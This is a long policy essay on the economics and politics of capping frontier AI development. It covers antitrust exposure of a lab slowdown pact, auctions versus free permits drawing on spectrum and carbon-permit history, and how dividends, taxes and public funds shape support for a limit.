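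The legal protection for lobbying does not cover every attempt to influence a rule. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring paid for 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Although many local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, the Supreme Court refused to treat the scheme as protected lobbying because a private body with a financial interest in the result had made the decision. AI companies that wrote their own pacing standard could be denied protection for the same reason.

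Under antitrust law, the main question is who set the limit. The answer makes little difference to the companies' profits, since a cap on research spending saves them the same amount whether they agree on it or Congress imposes it. The distinction matters because a legislature can hear from customers and competitors, set conditions and claim some of the rent.

### How wide a waiver?

Anthropic first raised the antitrust problem in 2024, when it was far behind OpenAI in sales. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the company asked the US government that year to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. This timing weakens the theory that Anthropic invented the issue to protect its lead, although asking for guidance is much milder than asking for a waiver.

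Whether a waiver would create a rent depends on what it covers. If it only let companies share accident reports or test one another's models, they would compete as hard as before. Letting them agree on how fast to improve their models could save them billions in research costs. In 2026 the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, suggested a similar test to federal regulators, based on whether cooperation is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. An agreement on pace would have difficulty passing this test because it deliberately restricts innovation.

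In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they accept that companies need some way to discuss safety, and they propose a structure for the talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of contributors whether rivals that slow down for safety need special legal protection. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can accommodate genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead suggests that regulators could issue guidance on safety cooperation in the meantime.

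The Justice Department can promise in its guidance not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk, and even then the companies would still be subject to European competition law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown harms them by making a paid subscription less valuable, according to an Associated Press report published by CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

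The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

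They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because a good motive would not make a per se illegal agreement lawful.

The hard part for the plaintiffs is proving that the companies made an agreement and that it limits output. A company may lawfully copy a competitor's public announcement if it decides to do so independently. OpenAI's clearest promise in September was to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, and admitting them doesn't by itself slow anything down. The companies' weeks of private work together could matter more, depending on what they discussed.

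The plaintiffs must also show what they lost. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 less per month to 10 million people for a year, they would lose $120 million, and the court could award $360 million. But nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If the case survives the companies' attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about why each company supported a slowdown. Those messages would be better evidence of motive than anything either side has offered so far.

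## Would auctioning the rights remove the incumbents' advantage?

An auction would make the leading AI companies pay for the rights, but they could still buy most of them. A company that dominates a market can often outbid a newcomer, because it has more to gain from staying dominant than the newcomer has from getting in.

### When the first owner doesn't matter

In 1972 the economist David Montgomery proved that if a permit market is competitive and trading costs nothing, who receives the permits first does not affect who ends up using them. Suppose an established developer could earn 40 from a permit and a newcomer could earn 50. If the state gives the permit to the newcomer, the newcomer uses it. If the state gives it to the established developer, that company earns more by selling it to the newcomer for between 40 and 50 than by using it. If the state auctions the permit, the newcomer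 wins with a bid just over 40. The newcomer uses the permit in all three cases, but the money is distributed differently.

If AI permits worked this way, giving them to the leading companies would make those companies richer without protecting them from competition. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, explain that this result can fail if some companies have market power, trading is costly, companies don't try to minimise their costs, or the number of free permits depends on what a company does later. They found support for the result in some real permit markets but not all.

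Montgomery's result also assumes that anyone with a good project can borrow cheaply. Suppose an established developer and a start-up each need permits worth $300 million, neither has spare cash, and lenders charge 15% a year. If both have to buy, each pays $45 million a year in interest. If the established developer gets its permits free, it avoids that interest and can borrow to buy chips instead. An auction removes this advantage, but a rival rich enough to buy permits without borrowing would still have an advantage over the start-up.

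Free permits can also keep a weak company in business. Suppose a developer loses $20 million a year, not counting its free permits, which are worth $100 million and which it would forfeit if it closed. It will stay open, even if a newcomer could make better use of its chips and staff. American power companies kept their sulphur allowances when they shut a plant, so the allowances gave them no reason to keep it running. Most EU governments, by contrast, cancelled the free carbon permits of plants that closed.

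### Free permits for running AI models

Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade*, published in January 2026, makes a detailed case for free permits. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies and universities compete, and catastrophic risk is a side issue. Their cap would cover running models for customers but not training them, because they fear that a limit on all computing would damage research. Each year a regulator would give every company above a size threshold

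A = O × B × C

permits. O is the amount of computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computing, and C is an adjustment that normally equals 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that behaves like a monopolist.

Suppose B and C are both 1. A company that does 1,000 units of computing receives 1,000 permits. If its equipment needs 0.8 permits per unit, it uses 800 and can sell 200. If its equipment needs 1.1 permits per unit, it has to buy 100.

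Bornstein and Bedi reject an auction because they expect companies to move abroad to avoid paying, a response they call "AI leakage". But a company that received a fixed number of free permits could sell them and move anyway. Free permits discourage a move only if a company has to keep operating in the country to receive them, as it would under this formula.

Like the EU's benchmarks, the formula gives companies less reason to cut output, and it can reward expansion. The company that needs 0.8 permits per unit receives one permit for each extra unit and has 0.2 left over. If a permit costs $10, the company gains $2 from every extra unit, on top of what customers pay. The regulator could base permits on average output over two years, as the EU does, but this would only delay the reward.

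Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under their system, but the proof treats each company's number of permits as fixed. In their model, more computing (x) improves a company's results by less and less, and each unit costs a. The company chooses the x that maximises

−1/x^k − a × x,

where k describes how quickly the results improve. Without permits, the best choice is

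x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1)).

Permits that cost b per unit of computing raise the cost of each unit from a to a + b. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company cuts its computing from 1 to 0.5.

The result changes if permits grow with output, as they do under the formula. A company at the benchmark gets back every permit it uses, so it would still do 1 unit of computing. The company that needs only 0.8 permits per unit would do 2 units, twice as much as with no system. A regulator could hold the total down by scaling back everyone's permits, but then a growing company's extra permits would come partly from the others' allocations.

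They also argue that small, efficient companies could earn money by selling spare permits. Some could, but the number they can sell depends on size as well as efficiency. Suppose the benchmark gives companies one permit per unit of computing. A small company that does 100 units and needs 0.8 permits per unit can sell 20. A company 100 times larger that needs 0.98 permits per unit can sell 200. A company below the size threshold receives no permits, so it has none to sell.

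The formula also does little for a company with more efficient software. If the company finds a way to answer the same questions with half the computing, O halves and so does its allocation. Yet Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which saved computing through better model design. Newcomers with the latest chips might benefit more from the formula, since older chips usually need more power per computation. Matsuoka expects established companies to keep their old chips in service longer if the memory shortage continues. They might then have to buy permits from newcomers that could afford new equipment.

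### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

The United States has used two methods to give away rights to the radio spectrum and a third, auctions, to sell them. From 1927 it held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants tried to persuade officials that they would serve the public best. The lawyer Leo Herzel proposed auctions in 1951, as did the economist Ronald Coase in 1959, but Congress did not authorise them until 1993 (Hazlett, 1995, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*).

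Applications for mobile phone licences overwhelmed the hearings. For the first cellular licences, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dropped live testimony and compared applicants on a few points, mainly the area they would cover. It still received nearly 200 applications, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*.

In 1982 Congress allowed lotteries for licences. Anyone who met minimum requirements could enter, and winners could resell their licences. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that cellular licences drew nearly 400,000 applications and that some winners made tens of millions of dollars by luck alone.

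If trading had been as easy as Montgomery's theorem assumes, the licences would soon have reached the companies best able to use them. Kwerel and Strack, who worked for the FCC, explain in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) why resale can take years. A phone company building a network needs licences for many neighbouring areas, and each owner can hold out for a higher price once the company has bought the rest.

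The FCC began auctioning spectrum licences in July 1994. Its *Completed Spectrum Auctions* lists ten nationwide paging licences that sold for $617 million in five days. By February 2001 the agency had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion. It told Congress that an auction took 233 days on average, compared with 412 for a lottery and 720 for a hearing. The agency was defending its own programme, and the three methods covered different services in different years, but the gap is large.

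Auctions moved most of the windfall from lucky applicants to the Treasury. They also reduced wasteful rent-seeking, since applicants competed by bidding money instead of using lawyers' and engineers' time. Auctions don't seem to have made phone calls more expensive. Kwerel and Strack report that cellular companies with free licences charged no less than competitors that had paid for theirs. Companies likewise charge for free emission permits as if they had bought them.

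It is less clear that auctions helped small companies. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* reports the agency's count that 484 of 608 winners belonged to groups the law favoured, mainly small businesses. But the FCC had reserved hundreds of licences for these groups, and its count gives a company that won one rural licence the same weight as AT&T.

Kwerel and Strack argue that small companies can compete in any auction because investors will back the best business plan. That holds only if the best plan is also the most profitable, and keeping a competitor out can be more profitable than serving customers well.

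### Paying to keep a rival out

Suppose one developer has a monopoly that earns it 100, and the state auctions a licence that would let a newcomer compete. If the newcomer wins, competition lowers prices and each company earns 40, so the newcomer will bid up to 40. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins the licence and 40 if it loses, so it will bid up to 60. It therefore wins with a bid just over 40, keeps its monopoly, and still makes almost 60 after paying the state.

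The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out this logic for patents in 1982. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise their result, a monopolist will patent a technology it never uses if the patent costs less than the profit it saves by keeping competitors out.

The incumbent would outbid even a newcomer with a better service, one good enough to earn 55 in competition. The newcomer wins only if the two companies together would earn more than the monopoly does, for instance because the newcomer attracts new customers and earns 65 while the incumbent earns 40.

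The incumbent's advantage grows with what it already owns. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a formula for a company that has M licences and could buy one more. If each licence earns p₁ under monopoly and p₂ with a competitor, the incumbent will bid up to

p₂ + (M + 1) × (p₁ − p₂).

An incumbent would outbid a newcomer, because winning a new licence also protects its profits on the licences it already holds. Suppose each licence earns 50 if the incumbent wins the new one and 40 if a newcomer does. The newcomer would then bid at most 40. An incumbent with one licence would bid up to 60, which is the 50 it would earn on the new licence plus the 10 it would avoid losing on its existing one. An incumbent with four licences would bid up to 90.

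If entering the auction costs money, a newcomer that expects to lose will stay away. The incumbent then gets the licence at the minimum price, and the state loses most of the auction revenue.

Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the result assumes patents cannot change hands later. If they can, newcomers that are better at research win the race to invent, but customers may not get a choice of suppliers. In the example, a newcomer that won the licence could resell it to the incumbent for up to 60, more than the 40 it would earn by competing.

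An incumbent may bid high because its costs are lower, so a high bid doesn't prove that it wants to exclude anyone. Suppose a permit covers moving one petabyte of data from memory, and AI companies can charge $0.20 for that amount of work. On Matsuoka's cost figures, given earlier, an established company could pay about $0.146 for the permit, while a newcomer that still has to buy chips could pay only $0.026. Matsuoka expects this advantage to return with each generation of chips, because established companies always own the previous one.

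The American debate over a later spectrum auction centered on the same difficulty. The Justice Department had argued that incumbents in concentrated markets might bid partly to keep out competitors. The think tank ITIF (2015) accepted that this was possible but wanted a rigorous assessment of how likely it was before regulators restricted anyone's bidding. That likelihood is hard to assess because a company can always say it needs the rights for its own customers.

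### One licence or many permits

Keeping a newcomer out usually costs the incumbent much more when the state sells many small permits. Suppose the state sells 100 and the incumbent needs 50. Companies in other industries would buy the rest at 0.5 each. A newcomer would again earn 40 before paying for permits, and its arrival would again cost the incumbent 60.

If the newcomer needs 10 permits, it will pay up to 4 for each. To keep the newcomer out, the incumbent has to buy all but 9 of the 100 permits at that price. It would pay 364 for 91 permits, when it could have bought the 50 it needs for 25.

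| Permits the newcomer needs | Most it would pay for each | Permits the incumbent must buy | Extra cost to the incumbent | Worth paying to save 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 91 | 339 | No |
| 20 | 2 | 81 | 137 | No |
| 40 | 1 | 61 | 36 | Yes |

The last row matters for frontier AI because training a frontier model takes a large amount of computing at once, while a company that only runs models for customers can start small. If one training run takes 40% of a year's permits, the incumbent can block a challenger's run by buying only 11 more permits than it needs. Splitting the cap into thousands of permits doesn't help if the challenger still has to collect a large share of them.

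Plan A, which would auction permits to build compute and robots, relies on open bidding and free trade in the permits. Growiec and colleagues note that the plan would share out the proceeds but leave a narrow group owning the machines.

### Limits, reserved lots and discounts

The simplest protection is a limit on how much one company may hold. In the first big auction of mobile phone licences, which ended in 1995, such a limit kept existing cellular companies from buying large new blocks of spectrum where they already operated. The phone market gained new competitors, though the limit made the auction less competitive. Bazelon and colleagues report that bidders' initial deposits covered only 1.9 times the licences on offer.

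Limiting how many licences each company can buy may not help newcomers if the state sells the wrong number. When European countries auctioned spectrum for third-generation (3G) phones around 2000, most of them let each company buy only one licence. Britain had four established companies, so it sold five licences and reserved one for a newcomer. Switzerland also had four established companies but sold only four licences. Potential newcomers there teamed up with the established companies before the bidding, and prices were extremely low. Germany and Austria each ended up with six licence holders, but only four survived in each country. As Cramton and colleagues observe, a regulator can create competitors that the market is too small to support.

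Reserving lots for small companies guarantees that some of them win, but not that they succeed. In its "C block" auction, which ended in 1996, the FCC admitted only companies with less than $125 million in annual revenue and less than $500 million in assets. Winners were to pay 10% up front and the rest over ten years at a low interest rate. Bids came to about $10 billion. The four largest bidders accounted for about three-quarters of that, but the top three went bankrupt and the fourth failed to make its down payment.

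The payment terms encouraged gambling. Suppose a licence will be worth either 150 or 60, with equal odds, for an average of 105. A company that has to pay in full stops bidding at 105, but one that pays 10% down and the rest later can bid 120. If the licence turns out to be worth 150, it pays the rest and gains 30. If the licence is worth only 60, it defaults and loses its deposit of 12. On average it gains 9, so it outbids the company that has to pay in full.

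The largest winner, NextWave, had bid more than $4 billion. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not take them back for non-payment while the company was in bankruptcy. NextWave later returned most of its licences under a settlement and sold the rest to Verizon, one of the country's largest phone companies, for $3 billion. Most of the C block spectrum had gone unused for almost ten years.

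Large companies also found ways into the reserved lots. Under the FCC's rules, outside investors could own up to 85% of a small bidder as long as they did not control it. NextWave's backers included Sony and the chip designer Qualcomm. When another FCC auction raised $16.8 billion in early 2001, many small companies felt that a loose reading of the small-business rules had shut them out (Nobel 2001, *Spectrum Sale Leads to Controversy*).

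A discount for newcomers is more flexible than a reserved lot, because the incumbent can still win if it values the right enough. With a 25% discount, the newcomer in the earlier example could bid up to 53.3, because it would pay only 40 if it won. The incumbent would still win but would pay 53.3 instead of 40, so the state would raise more money without adding a competitor. The newcomer would win only if the discount exceeded a third. With a 40% discount, it could bid up to 66.7. The incumbent would drop out at 60, and the newcomer would pay 36.

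A discount also gives the incumbent a reason to bid through a small company acting as its front. With the 25% discount, the front could win with a bid of 53.3, pay 40 and then let the incumbent use the licence. Cramton and colleagues think that American discounts for small businesses had no major effect on competition between phone companies.

### Expiry dates and unused permits

Regulators sometimes take back a right that its owner doesn't use. This makes sense for spectrum, since an idle frequency benefits nobody. For AI training it could do harm. A developer could run computations it didn't need in order to keep its permits, and an unused permit may even reduce the risk the cap was meant to control. A better rule would let unused permits expire and allow their owners to sell them before then.

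Short terms make it more expensive for an incumbent to exclude newcomers, because it has to outbid them repeatedly. They also let a company that was too small to compete in one auction try in the next. TeleGeography reported that the FCC offered 22,631 ten-year local licences in a 2020 auction. But the owners could renew them, and a right the owner can expect to renew is worth almost as much as a permanent one.

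Very short permit terms make it risky to invest in a data centre. Suppose a start-up builds a data centre that takes five years to pay for itself, but can buy permits only a year ahead. If the price of permits doubles in the second year, it may be left with chips it cannot afford to use for training. Lenders are likely to charge a start-up more for that risk than they charge an established company. Selling some permits several years in advance would reduce the problem, provided the incumbents couldn't buy them all.

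### An auction with four large bidders

Suppose a regulator sells 1,000 permits a year for frontier training. Four large developers each value their first permit at $10 million and each further permit at $25,000 less than the one before. Five small developers each need 40 permits for a training run and would pay up to $6 million apiece. At a price of $5 million, each large developer wants 200 permits and the small developers want 200 in total. The regulator sells all 1,000 and collects $5 billion.

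A large developer could shut out the small ones only by pushing the price above $6 million a permit. At that price its three large rivals together would want only 480 permits, so it would have to buy the other 520 for about $3.1 billion. Even after using as many as it could, it would be about $1.6 billion worse off than in the ordinary auction. Its large rivals would also benefit from having fewer competitors, without buying permits they didn't want, so each large developer would prefer that another one bought the extra permits.

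The four could still do it together by buying 250 permits each. Each would then be only about $280 million a year worse off before counting the benefit of having fewer competitors, which could easily be worth more.

A limit of 225 permits per company would prevent this. Together, the large developers could buy at most 900, leaving 100 for others, enough for two small developers to train a model. In an ordinary year the limit would not restrict anyone, because each large developer wants only 200. A limit of 200 would leave room for all five small developers but would stop a large developer with a better or safer method from expanding.

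The limit creates a new problem if the small developers don't bid, perhaps because they cannot raise the money. The large ones could then buy only 900 of the 1,000 permits between them, so they would have no reason to bid against one another, and the price could fall to almost nothing without a secret agreement. A minimum price of $4 million per permit would prevent this. Each large developer would still want its full 225 permits, so the state would collect $3.6 billion and could offer the other 100 permits again later.

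The regulator could sell 250 permits every three months, each valid for a year, and apply the limit to all the unexpired permits a company holds. Small developers could then buy permits in stages and would need less credit from the state. They would receive each permit only after paying for it, so a bankrupt company could not tie up permits it had never paid for, the way NextWave tied up its licences.

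Fronts would be the hardest part to police, because large AI companies already own parts of one another. Google, for example, develops its own models and is also a major investor in Anthropic. The regulator could count permits in proportion to ownership. If one large developer owned 15% of another that held 200 permits, 30 of those would count towards its own limit. If it also held 200 permits itself, its total would be 230, and under a limit of 225 it would have to sell five permits or some of its shares. The regulator would also have to look at contracts, since a large developer could have the exclusive right to use a small one's models without owning any of its shares.

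## How do taxes, auction revenue and dividends change the politics?

If the state auctions or taxes the right to develop AI, companies lose the rent that might have led them to support a limit. The state gains money it can use to win other supporters. Whether this makes a limit easier to pass and keep depends on who gets the money and whether they notice it.

### Dividing the rent

In the worked example, a cap of 50 units created a rent of 1,500 and cost customers 1,950. Suppose there are five AI companies and their only customers are the country's 300 citizens. Sixty heavy users bear 80% of this loss, or 26 each, while the other 240 lose about 1.6 each.

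If the state auctions the permits and shares the 1,500 equally, each citizen receives 5. A heavy user is still worse off by 21, but a light user gains about 3.4. Citizens as a group lose 450, before counting the benefit of lower risk, but four out of five gain.

| Use of the 1,500 | Companies | Treasury | Citizens | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | The five companies | Customers and would-be competitors |
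| Auction, money goes to the budget | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | People who benefit from the spending | Companies and customers |
| Auction, equal dividend | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | Light users | Companies and heavy users |
| A mixture | 180 | 320 | 1,000 | Light users and people who benefit from the spending | Heavy users |

The mixture gives companies 12% of the permits, the share that covered their losses in the earlier example with rising costs. The companies would then have little reason to fight the limit, and light users would still gain about 1.7 each.

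But the people who gain from a dividend may not defend it. If the state switched from an auction to free permits, each company would gain 300 a year and each citizen would lose 5. As with the American peanut programme, the companies would have far more reason to lobby than the citizens.

A dividend can be more attractive at home when some of the customers are abroad. If 40% of the customers' loss fell on foreigners, citizens would lose 1,170 and receive 1,500, a gain of 330 even without any reduction in risk. Foreigners would lose 780 and receive nothing, so their governments would have good reason to object.

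Raising money can also make a law easier to pass. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Congress used reconciliation to tax CFCs in 1989 and authorise spectrum auctions in 1993. But Senate rules exclude measures that affect the budget only incidentally, so a tax on AI might qualify when a cap or a licence did not.

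### Plan A's permits and dividend

The fullest proposal for sharing the rent from an AI limit is Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a scenario the group recommends, not one it predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

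Countries that join the agreement restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total number of robots and the total amount of compute. Governments auction the tradable permits that companies need for each new robot or unit of compute. The caps let the totals quadruple every year, which is generous by ordinary standards. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, plus compute equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

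The US government pays most of the permit revenue to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, rising to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The government also pays adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. It excludes China because China has its own AI boom.

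These figures are scenario assumptions, but the 2032 figure is at least consistent with the permit price. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost around $12 trillion. If the number of robots rose from 20 million to 80 million that year, selling 60 million permits at $200,000 each would raise the same amount, not counting any revenue from compute.

That is more than a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The dividend for 2035 would cost $270 trillion, more than twice the world's current annual output. The payments therefore depend on extraordinary growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in the scenario the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Plan A puts the chance of something like this scenario happening at 5–20%.

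If so few people had jobs, the dividend would be most households' main income, and almost everyone would have a reason to defend the permit sales. A government introducing a limit much sooner could not count on that support when the new limit most needed it, because the dividend would be smallest at the start. If permits raised $50 billion a year, each adult would receive about $185, which many people would hardly notice.

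Growiec and colleagues find that Plan A amounts to a tax on capital (here, compute and robots) plus a basic income that rises with the tax revenue. They think the permits would be harder for companies to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because the state collects the money before anyone builds the machines.

They also expect that if a capital tax paid for a basic income, capital owners would lobby to make the income grow more slowly than their profits. The same could happen to Plan A's dividend. If permit revenue grew by 50% a year and the law capped the dividend's growth at 20%, the dividend's share of the revenue would fall by about two-thirds in five years.

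### Taxing rents, compute or tokens

A government that gave permits away could still recover part of the rent through a tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish rents from the normal return that investors need in order to invest. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing a rent doesn't, because the investment would have been worthwhile without the rent.

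A tax on compute can be classified as a tax on capital. A tax on the tokens a model produces is a tax on consumption if only final consumers pay it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax of this kind, which exempts AI services that one business sells to another. In their example, the tax adds 10% to the price.

The table applies three taxes to the worked example, in which each unit of AI services needs one chip. The first takes 80% of any profit above the normal return, the second charges 10 per chip, and the third adds 10% to the seller's price. All customers are final consumers.

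| Tax | Price without a cap | Revenue without a cap | Price with 50 free permits | Revenue with 50 free permits | Rent the companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the rent | 20 | 0 | 50 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 10 per chip | 30 | 700 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10% on tokens | 22 | 156 | 50 | 227 | 1,273 |

Without a cap, customers pay all of the chip tax and the token tax through higher prices. With the cap, the price stays at 50 and the companies pay each tax out of their rent, as in the earlier example of a tax on capped sales. A government could therefore truthfully tell voters that a modest tax on capped AI services would cost them nothing extra.

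For the same reason, Plan A's permits can resemble a capital tax without discouraging investment as such a tax normally does. The cap already sets how many robots and how much compute companies can add. The permit price takes the scarcity value of a new machine and leaves its owner a normal return.

Of the options in the table, a tax on rents raises the most money, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that officials may struggle to tell a rent from the return on an earlier risky investment, such as training a model. An auction would not require officials to make that distinction.

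Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on compute taxes to raise revenue while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They set aside taxes meant to reduce harm, so their advice doesn't count against a compute tax intended to slow AI development.

Irwin and colleagues note that governments would collect the token tax where customers use AI, so countries without AI companies of their own could raise money from it. But Growiec and colleagues expect its revenue to become insignificant in the long run. In their model, hardware is the scarce input once AI can do all essential work, and owners of AI software earn a shrinking share of total income.

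### Giving the public shares

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed another way to spread the gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a national fund, started partly with money from AI companies. It would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns to citizens. The fund doesn't require a limit on AI, but a limit would affect its returns.

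Suppose such a fund owned a tenth of each AI company in the worked example. If the companies received their permits free, the fund would receive 150 of the 1,500. Citizens as a group would still be 1,800 worse off, because they would pay the higher prices. Yet they could see the dividend in their bank accounts, while few would know what AI services would have cost without the cap. A small public stake could therefore make free permits more popular even though they would still leave the public worse off.

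Public ownership has support from people who agree on little else. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 20*, notes the similarity between OpenAI's fund, President Trump's interest in taking stakes in AI companies, and a fund proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Faivre and Cen report that Sanders would start his fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies based on their stock. The size of the stake matters as much as the principle. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration 5% of the company. Even if every company in the example gave up 5%, the public would receive only 75 of the 1,500.

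Epoch AI points out that a public fund would give citizens more control over companies than a basic income would, because the fund could vote its shares. It could vote against managers who lobbied for free permits. But its dividends would fall if the lobbying failed, so it would have a financial reason to support the lobbying. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would have less reason to protect AI companies, since many of its other companies would benefit from cheap AI.

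### Do rebates win support?

Carbon taxes provide the most direct evidence on whether returning the money to people makes them support a costly policy. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) studied rebates in Canada and Switzerland in *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing*. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the government introduced a carbon charge with rebates in 2019, and ran a separate large survey in Switzerland.

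Many people in Switzerland and Canada didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. This is easy to understand in Switzerland, where residents receive the money as a discount on their health insurance. Canadians at first received theirs as a credit when they filed their taxes.

The researchers then told some people how much they actually received in rebates. Support rose modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada the information may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty explained people's views of the rebates better than their financial interests did. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have allowed a higher carbon levy, even though the country had paid rebates for more than a decade.

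Canada later made its rebate easier to see. From 2022 the government paid it every three months, and in 2024 it renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in the year from April 2024. About 90% of the revenue went back to households, and most received more than they paid directly in carbon charges. The Conservative opposition nevertheless campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. Households received the last rebate later in April.

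The rebate may still have helped, since the charge became unpopular during a period of high inflation and might have ended sooner without it. But hiding a policy's cost may protect it better than returning the money. The government kept its separate carbon price for large industrial companies, even though that price came with no household rebate. Most voters never see the industrial price, while drivers saw the consumer charge in the price of petrol every time they filled up.

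AI permits would resemble the industrial price in that companies would buy them and customers would see only a more expensive subscription. Heavy users, many of them businesses, would probably work out the cause and complain.

Alaska shows that people can become strongly attached to a dividend when the money doesn't seem to come from them. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999 more than 80% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for the state budget. But the vote was advisory, and since 2018 the legislature has used the earnings to pay for a large part of state government. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

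A dividend from AI permits could also change how strict a limit citizens want. If they received all the auction revenue in the worked example, tightening the cap from 40 units to 20 would cut their combined payments from 1,600 to 1,200. Some might oppose the change even if it made them safer. Paying the dividend from a broadly invested fund, as Alaska does, would weaken the link between the cap and the dividend, because a fall in one year's permit revenue would hardly affect that year's payment.

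### When the government earns from the activity

A government that spends the auction revenue has the same conflict of interest. If AI became more dangerous and safety required a cap of 20 units, the treasury would collect 400 less a year than under a cap of 40. Officials who needed the money would have a reason to decide that 40 was safe enough. The incentive can also favor a tighter cap, since a government with a cap of 60 would earn more by lowering it to 40.

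Taking a share of companies' sales revenue gives the state an incentive to set a looser limit than it would if it auctioned permits. If the state gave the permits away and took 25% of sales revenue, its takings would peak at 625, with a cap of 50. Companies bear the cost of supplying the extra units, so the state gains even from sales that add little or nothing to the total rent.

The United States tried to take such a share of Nvidia's sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits, and it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to the government's request for 15% of its revenue from these sales, Caixin Global (2025) reported. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 in China if the government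 received 25%. The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, according to Caixin Global.

The payments may have had little to do with the government's decisions to allow chip sales, although charging more for permission to sell a stronger chip looks like selling exceptions to its own limit. The first reversal came before the 15% deal, and the United States was negotiating with China over trade at the time of the second. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. That is evidence that the administration wanted the sales, but it doesn't show that the payments were the reason.

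The government received little from the arrangement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could charge a 25% import tariff. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. China was also restricting imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number had arrived and that the American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000. If two buyers had each bought that many at $30,000 a chip, the tariff would have raised $1.5 billion, a tiny sum compared with yearly federal revenue of more than $5 trillion.

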